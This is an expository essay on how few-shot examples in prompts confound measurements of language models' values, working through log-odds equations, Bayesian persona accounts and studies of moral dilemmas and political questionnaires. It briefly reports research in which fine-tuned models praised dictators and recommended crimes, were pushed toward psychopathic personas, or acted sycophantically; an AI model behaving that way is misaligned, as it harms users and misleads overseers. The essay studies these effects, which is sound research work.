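# Few-shot prompting as a confound in measuring language-model values and preferences

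## What it takes to say that a model holds a value

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers give such models moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and policy trade-offs, and report the answers as the models' values, such as a preference for honesty over loyalty or for one outcome over another. Developers and scientists use these reports to judge whether a model is safe or can stand in for human respondents. In few-shot prompting, the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it replies, includes worked questions and answers, known as examples, ahead of the question of interest. Examples show the model what kind of reply the user wants, but they can also change which value the reply favours.

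*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) presents 1,730 dilemmas that each set two respectable values against each other. In one, a woman discovers that her brother has been cheating on his wife. She can urge him to confess, which favours truth, or keep the secret, which favours loyalty. Suppose a model gets this question zero-shot, meaning with no examples in the prompt, and chooses the confession. A researcher then adds ten other dilemmas to the start of the prompt, each with a worked answer that favours loyalty, and the same model chooses to keep the secret. It is then unclear which answer reflects a value the model holds.

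Yuan and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can pick up a person's priorities from examples, so they counted how often it dropped its original choice when the examples favoured the other side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most responsive of their 2024 models, did so in 44 percent of cases. For their purposes such a switch would be a success, but anyone trying to measure the model's own values would have to treat it as contamination, although the transcripts would be identical.

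### Models, prompts and instruments

"The model" can mean either a base model or an instruction-tuned one, which makes it harder to say that a model holds a value. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers first train a network only to continue text, producing a base model. They then train it on dialogues, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies, to produce an instruction-tuned model that acts as an assistant. The paper also mentions a prompt with fourteen sample conversations that makes a base model behave as a rudimentary assistant. Without such examples, a base model may give researchers no usable answer. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave the same value tests to 15 base and 20 instruction-tuned configurations, and 18 of the 35 lacked the usable replies needed to compare ratings with choices. The researchers recorded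 these as missing data, which seems right because failing to produce a valid answer does not show that a model is indifferent.

Besides examples, a prompt may contain a system prompt, which sets the model's role or rules before the conversation, and a surrounding task, such as writing a news article in which the question comes up. The prompt also determines the answer format, which can be a letter, a rating, a choice with a neutral option, or free text.

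Researchers mostly use three instruments. In a rating questionnaire, the model scores statements or proposed responses one at a time. In a pairwise choice, it picks between two items, often as a forced choice with no neutral answer, and the researcher builds a ranking from many picks. A dilemma adds a story in which each action represents a value. The instruments can give different results for the same situation. Chetvergov and colleagues describe a case in which the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight pairwise comparisons, and then, writing freely, focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. Each instrument yields an elicited preference, which is a preference inferred from the answers under one stated set of prompt conditions.

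A confound is a feature of the measurement that changes the answer and that a researcher can mistake for the value under study. Personality questionnaires supply a clean worked case. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer to one item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b a bias towards one end of the scale whatever the item's content, and ε noise. The factor k is +1 for a statement that a high scorer should endorse ("I worry about things", for neuroticism) and −1 for one that a high scorer should reject ("I keep my cool"). If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both, the difference between its answers is zero, so the estimated trait is at the midpoint of 3. Their average is 4, so the estimated bias is one point. On a questionnaire made up only of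 statements about worrying, the same model would very reliably look neurotic.

Across 56 instruction-tuned models, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models to this bias, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. This shows that answers can be systematic for reasons unrelated to content. The figures describe differences between models on personality scales, so they don't establish whether any one model leans towards truth or loyalty.

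### A working equation

The same reasoning carries over to a choice between two values, with more terms. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including the letters that stand for the options, and *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) treats those probabilities over the answer choices as the model's survey response. Where a developer keeps the probabilities hidden, researchers can ask the question many times and count. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of the other and taking the natural logarithm gives the log-odds. Zero means an even split. For the brother's secret, let positive numbers favour loyalty and negative numbers truth. Then:

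log-odds of choosing loyalty = leaning on content + position effect + effect of examples + effect of system prompt and format + interactions

This decomposition is a way to account for a model's answer and doesn't imply that the network computes it in these steps. The leaning on content is the part due to the two actions themselves, regardless of their letters, and is what people usually mean by a model's value. The position effect is the advantage an option gains from its place or label. In the extreme case, called position lock, a model returns the same letter regardless of content. The effect of examples is the change that worked answers produce relative to zero-shot, and the next term is the corresponding change produced by the system prompt and the answer format. Interactions cover every case in which the effects don't add up, for instance if examples changed the choice of letter but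 not the free-text answers.

Suppose content contributes −2.0, a clear leaning towards truth, and position contributes +0.4 because loyalty is in the slot that the model favours. With the other terms at zero, the total is −1.6, which makes the chance of choosing loyalty 17 percent. Ten loyalty examples that together add 2.5 raise the total to +0.9 and the chance to 71 percent, although the content term is unchanged. Counterbalancing, which means presenting each option equally often in each position, cancels the position effect. The zero-shot total is −1.6 in one order and −2.4 in the other, and the average is the content term of −2.0.

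Using log-odds also helps prevent percentages from being misread. A shift of 1 raises the share of "loyalty" answers from 50 to 73 percent in an evenly split model, but only from 95 to 98 percent in a model that already favors loyalty. A study that counts changed answers will therefore tend to find that few-shot examples have a larger effect on close dilemmas than on lopsided ones, even where the shift in log-odds is the same.

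One prompt yields only one total, which isn't enough to work out five separate terms. The examples in Yuan and colleagues' study make two of them hard to separate. When they generated their dilemmas, they tied the first action to one value of the pair and the second action to the other, and each example set chooses either the first action every time or the second every time. A model that keeps the brother's secret after ten such examples may have picked up a preference for loyalty or, equally, a habit of answering with the second action. Only prompts that vary the value and the order of the actions separately can distinguish these explanations.

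The content term has a deeper problem. Researchers can remove the effect of examples by leaving them out, but the options must always appear in some order and the reply must take some form. A leaning based on content is therefore always relative to some reference condition.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

A report that a model "prefers truth to loyalty" can mean any of three things. The most modest is the prompt claim, that the model answered this way under this prompt. To support it, a study needs to report the exact wording and the share of valid replies, and to repeat the prompt enough times to rule out a fluke. Alexander and Kling (2026) borrow their standards from economists' surveys about goods without a market price. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, they put the standard error of a vote share near one half at about 0.15 for ten draws. A seven-to-three split is therefore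 very weak evidence of a leaning.

Getting the same answer repeatedly adds little further evidence that a model holds a value. Alexander and Kling asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for water-quality policies that cost between $20 and $3,000 a year. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round draws, even at $3,000 for a household earning $75,000. Yet when the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax for a richer household, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. They did not swap the order of "Yes" and "No", and they acknowledge that a bias towards yes could explain why the votes did not change with the price.

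A range claim is a claim that the model tends to answer that way across a stated range of uses. Supporting it requires sampling the tasks, system prompts and formats that users will actually bring, testing both option orders, and reporting the spread of results as well as the average. Chetvergov and colleagues, for example, accept a result as general only if at least 80 percent of the data are valid in each of four collections of situations, the direction agrees in at least three of them, and dropping any one collection never reverses the overall sign. Even a result that meets these criteria supports a claim only about the range they sampled.

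The disposition claim, that the model has a tendency which holds across contexts, requires successfully predicting its behaviour in settings that played no part in the measurement. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to behave in a specific task and then gave them the task. Within one conversation, stated intention and behaviour correlated at 0.40, about as high as in people, when the researchers excluded a test of implicit bias, where theory predicts a mismatch. But the model's questionnaire answers were still in the prompt and might alone have produced the agreement, so the researchers also ran the two parts in separate conversations. Behaviour on the implicit-bias test reproduced almost perfectly across conversations, honesty reproduced partly, and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what others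 say, did not reproduce at all. In these models, a disposition claim therefore looks reasonable for implicit bias but unsupported for sycophancy.

All of this evidence bears on whether answers hang together. As Alexander and Kling stress, coherent answers are not thereby correct ones.

### Noise and stable preferences

Economists and psychologists have argued for half a century over whether answers that change with the procedure show that no stable preference exists. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino in which participants chose between two bets, one likely to win a modest sum and one with a small chance of winning a large sum. Of the participants who chose the likely win, 87 percent set a higher selling price on the other bet. This violates procedure invariance, the requirement that choosing and pricing express the same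 preference.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that a divergence of this kind proves less than it seems to. In their model, each person has one fixed value for a gamble, and choices and stated prices both reflect that value with random error, though the amount of error can differ. For example, a person might value a gamble at $12 and be offered $14 for certain instead. If the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $2 in prices, the same preference leads the person to take the certain sum 69 percent of the time and, 84 percent of the time, to price the gamble below $14.

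Any test of whether preferences are stable also tests assumptions about noise and about how much people differ (heterogeneity), so a rejection may mean that the preferences are unstable or that the assumptions are wrong. The result can change with the data and assumptions used. When O'Donoghue and colleagues compared only overall proportions in 323 earlier experiments, they could statistically distinguish just 20 percent of them from what stable preferences allow, even under their strictest assumptions. When they used data linking each person's choices to that person's prices, and assumed normal distributions, they rejected stability in roughly 80 percent of 84 groups of experiments.

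Their subjects were people choosing between gambles, so applying the findings to language models is an inference, but one result seems to transfer well. If noise is symmetric around zero, a single respondent with a stable preference must land on the same side of 50 percent under both procedures. Experiments on people can rarely check this because they pool many individuals, but a researcher can sample one model hundreds of times. In the invented example, extra noise could raise the 17 percent towards 50, but not to 71. The examples must therefore have either changed the preference or biased the measurement, and we cannot tell which from the two percentages alone.

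### Whether there is an answer without a context

Some researchers would reject that last choice as a false one. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, hold that reported preferences are "context-conditioned measurements", so the prompt is part of what is measured. They gave five models the same pairwise choices as bare questions and inside writing tasks such as a news article or a Reddit post. When the models ranked countries, all five leaned further towards the Global North under the bare question than they did on average across contexts. If that holds generally, there is no special reason to treat a zero-shot answer as the model's real one. It is the answer the model gives when the prompt provides little context, which is unusual for a deployed system.

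The position has a long history in the study of people. Slovic reads the evidence as showing that people often construct a preference while answering, and opens with a passage from Tversky and Thaler in which a baseball umpire says of his calls that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Moral psychology has a parallel dispute, which *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) applies to language models. Situationists doubt that character traits explain much, and point to experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Their critics either challenge the experiments or redefine traits to include sensitivity to circumstances.

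That revision still allows for stable dispositions, since a fixed disposition need not produce a fixed answer. Marks and colleagues attribute an AI assistant's traits to a character, the Assistant, that later training refines, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Others fit a single hidden scale of utility to many pairwise choices and treat the leftover inconsistency as random. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model a propensity such as risk aversion as a hidden quantity, where success on a task is likely only if the quantity falls within a certain range. The propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This is the right kind of evidence for a disposition claim, but the researchers had deliberately pushed their models' propensities in one direction or the other. The result shows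 that a tendency, once in place, carries over to new tasks, and is weaker evidence that the tendency would survive a prompt pushing the other way.

Much of the disagreement is about how large the interactions in the working equation are. If the leaning towards truth keeps its sign and rough size under every order, format and surrounding task, one number describes it well and it is useful to call it a disposition. If the interactions are as large as the leaning, we can at most list leanings, each with its context. Kocielnik and colleagues' contrast between implicit bias and sycophancy suggests that the answer will differ between traits.

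## How examples in a prompt can change an answer

Putting ten dilemmas with loyalty answers before the question about the brother's secret can, in at least four ways, make a model more likely to choose to keep the secret. The model may copy an answer label, such as the letter B, because that label is the most common or most recent in the examples. It may learn the format and return a letter where it would otherwise have written a paragraph of advice. It may infer what kind of person is answering and answer as that person would. Or it may infer the rule that loyalty outweighs truth when the two conflict, and apply it to the new case. Only the last two depend on which actions the dilemma describes.

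In-context learning is a model's general ability to pick up a task from its prompt while its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Researchers have studied it mainly on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. In these tasks, the experimenter knows the right answer and can see when the examples lead the model to a wrong one.

### Copying the commonest or latest label

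In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave versions of GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, four film reviews labelled Positive or Negative and asked them to label another. They drew ten sets of four examples and ran each set in every possible order. With the smallest version, reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3 percent, close to guessing, to 93.4 percent.

Two biases explain much of this. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the most frequent label in the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt. When the two conflict, recency bias can be stronger. After three Positive examples and one final Negative, the model labelled nearly 90 percent of reviews Negative, although half of them were positive. The model also repeated answers from the examples when the answers were facts rather than a fixed pair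 of labels. Given four examples, it repeated one of their answers 50.2 percent of the time, although one of those answers was correct only 24.7 percent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases usually amount to a simple shift in the model's probabilities. When they replaced the review with "N/A", which has no sentiment, the model still gave Positive a probability of 61.8 percent. The prompt and label words alone had shifted the log-odds toward Positive by about 0.5. They went on to use such measurements to correct the model's answers. A shift like this produces visible mistakes on film reviews, but nothing would look wrong on a dilemma, where a model that answers B because the last example ended in B would appear to be choosing loyalty.

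Newer models seem less sensitive to order. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025) ran almost 10,000 experiments on three instruction-tuned models. When the examples represented every label equally, changing their order moved the average score of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, only between 0.783 and 0.793 out of 1. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, ranged from 0.706 to 0.778 on detecting sarcasm. These figures are averages over many runs, so they could hide larger swings between single prompts, like those Zhao and colleagues reported. The mix of labels also mattered. On the rarest emotion in a set of tweets, Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.439 with randomly drawn examples and 0.497 when every emotion appeared equally often in the examples.

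### Learning the form of the answer

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models learn a task from the answers in their examples, in which case wrong answers should greatly reduce performance. They gave models 16 examples and replaced the labels with random ones, using 26 datasets and six models, each with two methods of scoring the answers. Performance fell by no more than about 5 points in nearly every setup, and by 2.6 points on average in classification.

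Changing other parts of the examples usually reduced performance more. Performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most setups when the example texts were replaced with random sentences from an unrelated collection. It fell by 5 to 16 points when the labels were random English words and the model had to predict the label directly. Examples that did not pair a text with a label were about as useful as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model which labels are available, what kind of text to expect and how to format the reply, and that the ability to do the task comes from earlier training.

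That would be fairly reassuring for anyone measuring values, because ten loyalty answers would then teach the model little beyond how to answer. Later work removed much of that reassurance. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label experiment but recorded probabilities as well as answers. With random labels, the largest model they tested gave the right label a lower probability on all nine tasks. They suggest several reasons the earlier study missed this effect: it measured only accuracy, it stopped at 16 examples, all but one of its models were fairly small, and on some tasks the models may have been close to guessing.

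Kossen and colleagues also devised a task that no model could have seen in training. The model had to identify which of two co-authors of the paper had written a private message. All but one of the models beat chance, so these models must have learned something from how the examples in the prompt paired messages with names.

A harsher test reverses every label in the examples, so that each positive review is labeled Negative. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) scored models against the true labels, so a model that follows the reversed examples should do worse than chance. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent, while the GPT-3 models dropped only to about the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in training. Kossen and colleagues disagree,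 because the models in their experiments predicted reversed labels with less confidence than ordinary ones, no matter how many examples the prompt contained.

Both findings can be right. An answer can cross the 50 percent line while the model keeps some of its original leaning, and counting answers detects only the crossing. If value questions work the same way, loyalty examples could change which action a model chooses without erasing its earlier leaning towards truth. This is an inference from studies of film reviews and similar material, none of which covered loyalty.

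Kossen and colleagues also switched the labelling rule partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of ordinary and reversed examples, predictions favoured whichever rule came later. This differs from GPT-3's bias towards recent labels, because both labels occur under both rules. Balancing the letters A and B at the end of a prompt would therefore not be enough to prevent recency bias if the answers to the last few dilemmas all favoured loyalty.

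### Inferring who is answering

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a theory of why examples work at all. When a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Their explanation starts with training. A model predicts the next word of a document better if it works out what sort of document it is, for instance a short biography, in which a nationality tends to follow a name. They call this hidden property a latent concept. Examples in a prompt are evidence about the concept, and the answer is an average over the possibilities:

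p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts. Xie and colleagues prove that, as examples accumulate, the weight concentrates on the concept the examples share, provided that the evidence within each example outweighs the confusion caused by the unnatural jumps between examples. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the training documents have a simple statistical structure. The questions count as evidence along with the answers, which would help explain why random labels reduced performance so little in Min and colleagues' experiments.

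Small models trained on artificial documents built from five concepts learned from examples in the prompt. This ability did not appear when the training data contained only one concept, and it did not extend to concepts missing from training. Reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In some settings, the models were less accurate with a few examples than with none, perhaps because the prompt's layout was unfamiliar.

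In a question about values, the concept can be the kind of person who is answering. Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant is only one of many characters that models learn to simulate from their training text. Examples in a prompt could change how likely the model is to simulate each character. The following case uses invented numbers to illustrate how large that change could be.

Suppose there are only two possible answerers. One chooses truth with probability 0.8 and loyalty with probability 0.2, and the other does the reverse. Before any examples, the model gives the truth-favouring answerer a probability of 0.8. The chance of a truth answer is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

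Adding one example with a loyalty answer lowers the odds on the truth-favouring answerer from 4:1 to 1:1, because the loyalty-favouring answerer is four times as likely to have produced it. The chance of a truth answer becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. Each further loyalty example divides the odds by four.

| Loyalty examples | Probability of the truth-favouring answerer | Chance of a truth answer |
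|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The examples change only the probability that each answerer is the one responding, while both answerers' values stay the same. The zero-shot figure of 0.68 is a mixture of the two, so it describes neither of them, and it depends as much on the starting odds as on either answerer's preference for truth. The examples also have diminishing effects, because the chance of a truth answer can't fall below 0.20 however many loyalty answers the prompt contains.

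Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put this kind of account to a numerical test. They asked instruction-tuned models whether various statements were something they would say, after up to 128 examples answered in the manner of a psychopathic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or nihilistic persona. In their model, a "belief" is just the probability that the network in effect assigns to a persona, and

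log-odds of answering as the persona = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting log-odds, N the number of examples and γ the strength of the evidence. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before. Fitted to part of the data, the equation predicted the rest very well, with an average correlation of 0.98 across the five personas for Llama-3.1-8B.

With invented values of b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the persona's answer is 5 percent with no examples, 12 percent after one, 27 percent after four, 50 percent after nine and 88 percent after 25. A study with one example would find the model's values robust, while a study with 25 would find the opposite. Larger models may need far fewer examples, since Llama-3.1-70B began to match a persona after a few.

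Bigelow and colleagues also steered the models' internal activations towards or away from each persona, and found that the effects of the steering and the examples added up in log-odds. This gives some support to treating the terms of the working equation as additive, at least when examples are combined with steering. The fit was looser (a correlation of 0.87) for traits that models already tend to display, such as an interest in science. Honesty is presumably one of those traits, so I would not assume that the 0.98 correlation holds for a test of truth against loyalty.

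A good fit doesn't show that the network carries out Bayesian inference. In a strictly Bayesian model of interchangeable examples, order makes no difference, yet order mattered in several of the experiments above. Such a model's predictions also shouldn't drift on average when it draws further examples from its own predictions, a requirement called the martingale property. In the invented case, the next answer is truth with probability 0.68, which would raise the predicted probability of truth to about 0.76, or loyalty with probability 0.32, which would lower it to 0.50. The average is still 0.68. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on obtaining expert estimates from language models, cites evidence that real models violate this property. The Bayesian account is probably best read as a description of how answers move on average.

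### Swapping the labels

The shift from 0.68 to 0.24 could also come from copying. If loyalty was option B in all three examples and is option B again in the question about the brother, a model that repeats the most common label could match the table exactly without inferring anything about who is speaking.

A researcher can separate the two accounts by swapping the letters in the final question, so that keeping the secret is A and urging a confession is B, without changing the examples or the two actions. If the model is copying, it will keep answering B and will appear to favour truth. If it has inferred a loyal answerer, it will switch to A. The zero-shot question needs the same swap because of the position effect.

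Real models may respond to both the content and the letter, and swapping the letters can then separate the two effects. Suppose the examples raise the log-odds of loyalty by 2.5 when loyalty is B, but by only 0.5 when it is A. If the effects add, the content effect is the average of the two shifts, 1.5, and the letter effect is half their difference, 1.0. A researcher who tested only the first arrangement would have attributed the full 2.5 to content.

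The persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues have a similar safeguard. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that repeated one word would have matched it only half the time. Repetition therefore can't explain a rise towards 100 percent. Kossen and colleagues found related evidence in sentiment tasks where the letters A and B stood for negative and positive, or the reverse. Models learned both arrangements about equally well, which they could not have done by always giving the same letter.

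However, a Bayesian learner could also consider an answerer who always picks B, which would make copying one more hypothesis that the examples support. The swap shows whether the answer follows the letter or the content, which is what matters for measuring a value, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism behind either.

### A person or a rule

Even when an answer follows the content of the examples, they may have suggested either a loyal person or only a rule that loyalty outweighs truth. A loyal person might also forgive a friend's debt or turn down a job with a rival firm, so suggesting such a person could shift answers to questions far from the original dilemma. The rule should affect answers only when loyalty and truth conflict.

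Training experiments show how broad the first kind of inference could be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes models that were trained further on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to unrelated questions. Most of this disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. One explanation is that the model infers from careless or malicious code what kind of author wrote it, and this inference then affects everything else it writes. This is only an analogy for prompting, because further training changes the model's parameters and examples in a prompt do not.

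Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, tested whether base models give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They put other sentences before each pair, with no questions, letters or labels that a model could copy. When those sentences all broke the same grammatical rule as the bad sentence in the pair, the largest model's accuracy fell by more than 70 points. Sentences that broke different rules lowered it by up to 20 points, and unrelated Wikipedia text made almost no difference.

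Matching mistakes did much more damage than other mistakes, which suggests that the model picked up a specific regularity. If it had mainly inferred a careless writer, mistakes of any kind should have done similar damage. Other mistakes still had a smaller effect, so the model may also have inferred a careless writer to some extent. Sinha and colleagues found that neither shared words nor similar sentence structure could account for the result. The persona experiments don't show which explanation holds for values, since "answer as a narcissist would" could equally describe a character the model inferred or a rule it learned.

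### Comparing base models with assistants

Base models often need examples because they might otherwise continue a two-option dilemma with a third option, a reader's comment or another dilemma. Examples show that a single letter comes next, and Min and colleagues found that examples are most effective at showing this kind of format. An instruction-tuned model can usually answer with a letter when asked, without examples.

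If researchers give the base model examples but test the instruction-tuned version zero-shot, any difference in their answers could come from the prompts as well as from training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the content makes both models favour truth by 1.0 in log-odds, and that the examples push the base model 1.5 towards loyalty. The base model then chooses loyalty 62 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 27 percent. Training appears to have made the model more truthful, even though it did not change the model's leaning on content.

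Giving both models the same examples makes the comparison fairer, but the examples may still affect each model differently. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. When every label in the examples was reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 percent, which means it often followed the reversed labels. Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below chance. Yet with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", the instruction-tuned models learned better, and the smallest scored 9.6 points higher than its base version. Instruction tuning seems to have made these models better at learning new labels but less likely to abandon the usual meaning of familiar ones.

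This reluctance depends on the training data. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of the ability to follow reversed labels. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, finds a comparable difference in how base and instruction-tuned versions respond to their own earlier answers.

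A clean comparison requires testing each version of the model both with and without examples, but the base model may give no usable replies without them. Researchers can still read the probabilities of A and B and rescale them to add up to one, but if the model was about to write something else, the result describes a choice it was very unlikely to make. A more informative substitute is to test both versions with one set of examples that favours truth and then with another that favours loyalty. If the difference between the models changes sign with the examples, training alone can't explain it.

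### Evidence from tasks with right answers

Most of these experiments use tasks with right answers, and it isn't clear whether they overstate or understate how much examples would change a model's answers about values. A model trained on many film reviews will strongly favor calling a glowing one positive, and examples have to overcome that tendency to change its answer. When a model chooses between two respectable values, the odds may be closer to even, so the same shift in log-odds would change many more answers. But developers train assistants to be honest, and an assistant may favor honesty even more strongly than the correct label on a review.

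The age of the evidence adds to the doubt. GPT-3 and PaLM are several generations old, and Kossen and colleagues tested no models trained further on human feedback, as assistants commonly are. The persona experiments come closest to measuring values, and they use more recent instruction-tuned models. But developers deliberately suppress the main personas in those experiments, whereas an assistant might reasonably endorse both truth and loyalty.

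## Experiments that vary the examples

A researcher can measure how much examples shift a model's values by asking the same question several times and changing only the examples before it. Experiments that do this with moral or political questions are hard to find. Most studies of language-model values use a single prompt throughout. Yuan and colleagues come closest on moral dilemmas, and a Swiss group comes closest on political opinions. Other experiments are less directly relevant because they ask the model to predict someone else's choice or solve a task with a right answer.

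### Examples that always favour one value

Yuan and colleagues counted how often 20 models changed their zero-shot choice after one, five or ten examples that favoured the opposite value. In a separate condition, they gave no examples and stated the priority directly, for instance that loyalty is more important than truth. The table gives the percentage of choices that changed. A dash means that the paper plots the result but doesn't give the number.

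| Model | One example | Five examples | Ten examples | Stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.6 | 44.1 | – | 83.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.7 | 41.4 | 42.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 39.3 | 40.0 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 39.2 | 40.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | – | 28.3 | 18.7 | – |
| Yi-1.5-34B | – | 12.5 | 17.4 | – |

Going from one example to five at least doubled how often models changed their choices, wherever both figures are available. Going from five to ten made little difference for most models, and Qwen2-72B changed its choice less often with ten. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the design still shows what such a test can and can't distinguish.

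The figures for a single example may be mostly noise. Before adding any examples, Yuan and colleagues gave the models four versions of each dilemma, which differed in wording and in the order of the actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same choice in all four versions for 82.7 percent of dilemmas, so changing the wording or order changed its answer for the remaining 17 percent. The few-shot prompt also rewords the question slightly, from which action the model would recommend to which action the agent should take. The study did not include a run with examples that favour neither value, which would have shown how many of the 13.6 percent came from such incidental changes.

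In each set of examples, the chosen action is either always the first of two or always the second. But a model can't copy that position, because the prompt template in the appendix includes only the scenario and the chosen action written out in full, without a letter or the rejected alternative.

In the test question, however, each value within a dilemma keeps the same position. In the dilemma about the brother's secret, for example, truth is always Action A and loyalty is always Action B, and the few-shot prompt has no version with the order reversed. If a longer prompt made a model more likely to answer B for any reason, the change would look like a stronger preference for loyalty. Without examples, this would be a minor concern for the strongest models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action in both orders for 96.1 percent of dilemmas, but that consistency may not hold when the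 prompt includes examples.

After the examples, the template also includes an instruction that the model's choice "must be consistent with the moral principle preference in the exemplars". The changes therefore reflect both the examples and the instruction to follow them. I would expect fewer changes when someone adds examples only to show the answer format, without such an instruction, though nobody seems to have run that comparison on these dilemmas.

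### Real answers and random ones

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used as examples the answers that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had given to a voting-advice questionnaire. Each prompt contained one member's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions, on matters such as the retirement age and nuclear power, followed by one of seven statements about broader attitudes, such as that everyone benefits from a free market in the long term. The prompts did not tell the model to follow the examples. The researchers repeated this for every member and averaged the results.

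The bias score is the average probability that the model gives to "yes", minus the share of members who agreed. For example, 88.9 percent of members agreed that digitalisation offers more opportunities than risks. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of −73.1 points on this statement, so it gave "yes" an average probability of about 16 percent.

Haller and colleagues tested how much the answers in the examples mattered by replacing them with random ones and keeping the questions the same. They also reworded each of the seven statements 50 times and measured how much the bias score varied. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation was 23.3 points zero-shot, 16.5 with random answers and 16.2 with real ones. Nearly all of the gain in stability came from including examples, whether their answers were real or random, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that examples help mainly by showing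 the format. Real answers made more difference for the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, whose standard deviation was 30.1 points zero-shot, 19.9 with random answers and 11.5 with real ones.

Yet real and random answers could lead to different conclusions about the same model. The bias of Llama 3.1 405B on the free market changed sign between the two, as did that of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on environmental protection. This is probably the most direct evidence that the content of examples can change a measured opinion, because both conditions used the same questions and answer format. It also shows that a score can depend on the examples even if it stays fairly steady when the question is reworded.

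When Haller and colleagues shuffled the 60 examples or removed up to three-quarters of them, the last example also strongly influenced the result, much like the recency bias in film reviews. They acknowledge that removing examples shortens the prompt and drops particular questions at the same time.

Sometimes the number of examples seems to have created a bias on its own. With all 60 examples in the prompt, the base version of a small model called OLMo answered "no" in all 1,222 cases, which it did not do with shorter prompts. Taken at face value, its scores would mean that it strongly opposes free markets, redistribution and environmental protection.

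Haller and colleagues defend their method by arguing that averaging over a representative set of people cancels the influence of any one person's answers. They also argue that a model that ignores the examples and always favors one side is more biased than one that adjusts to them. Their defense is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model can stand in for a population. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted 84 percent of the answers given by members of parliament, compared with 62 percent for always guessing the majority view. But a bias near zero then means that the model imitates the members without leaning to one side, which is little evidence of how it would answer when not imitating anyone. The researchers concede that zero-shot answers may reflect a model's own predispositions more directly.

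Examples can change a model's moral answers even when they don't promote any particular value. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), random examples made a model accept the user's framing of a situation far more often, in 81.4 percent of posts. Targeted examples made it less sycophantic and less sensitive to the order of the options. The choice of examples also affected how often the model refused to take a side. Of 587 dilemmas with a clear consensus, it called 103 irresolvable after random examples and 32 after targeted ones.

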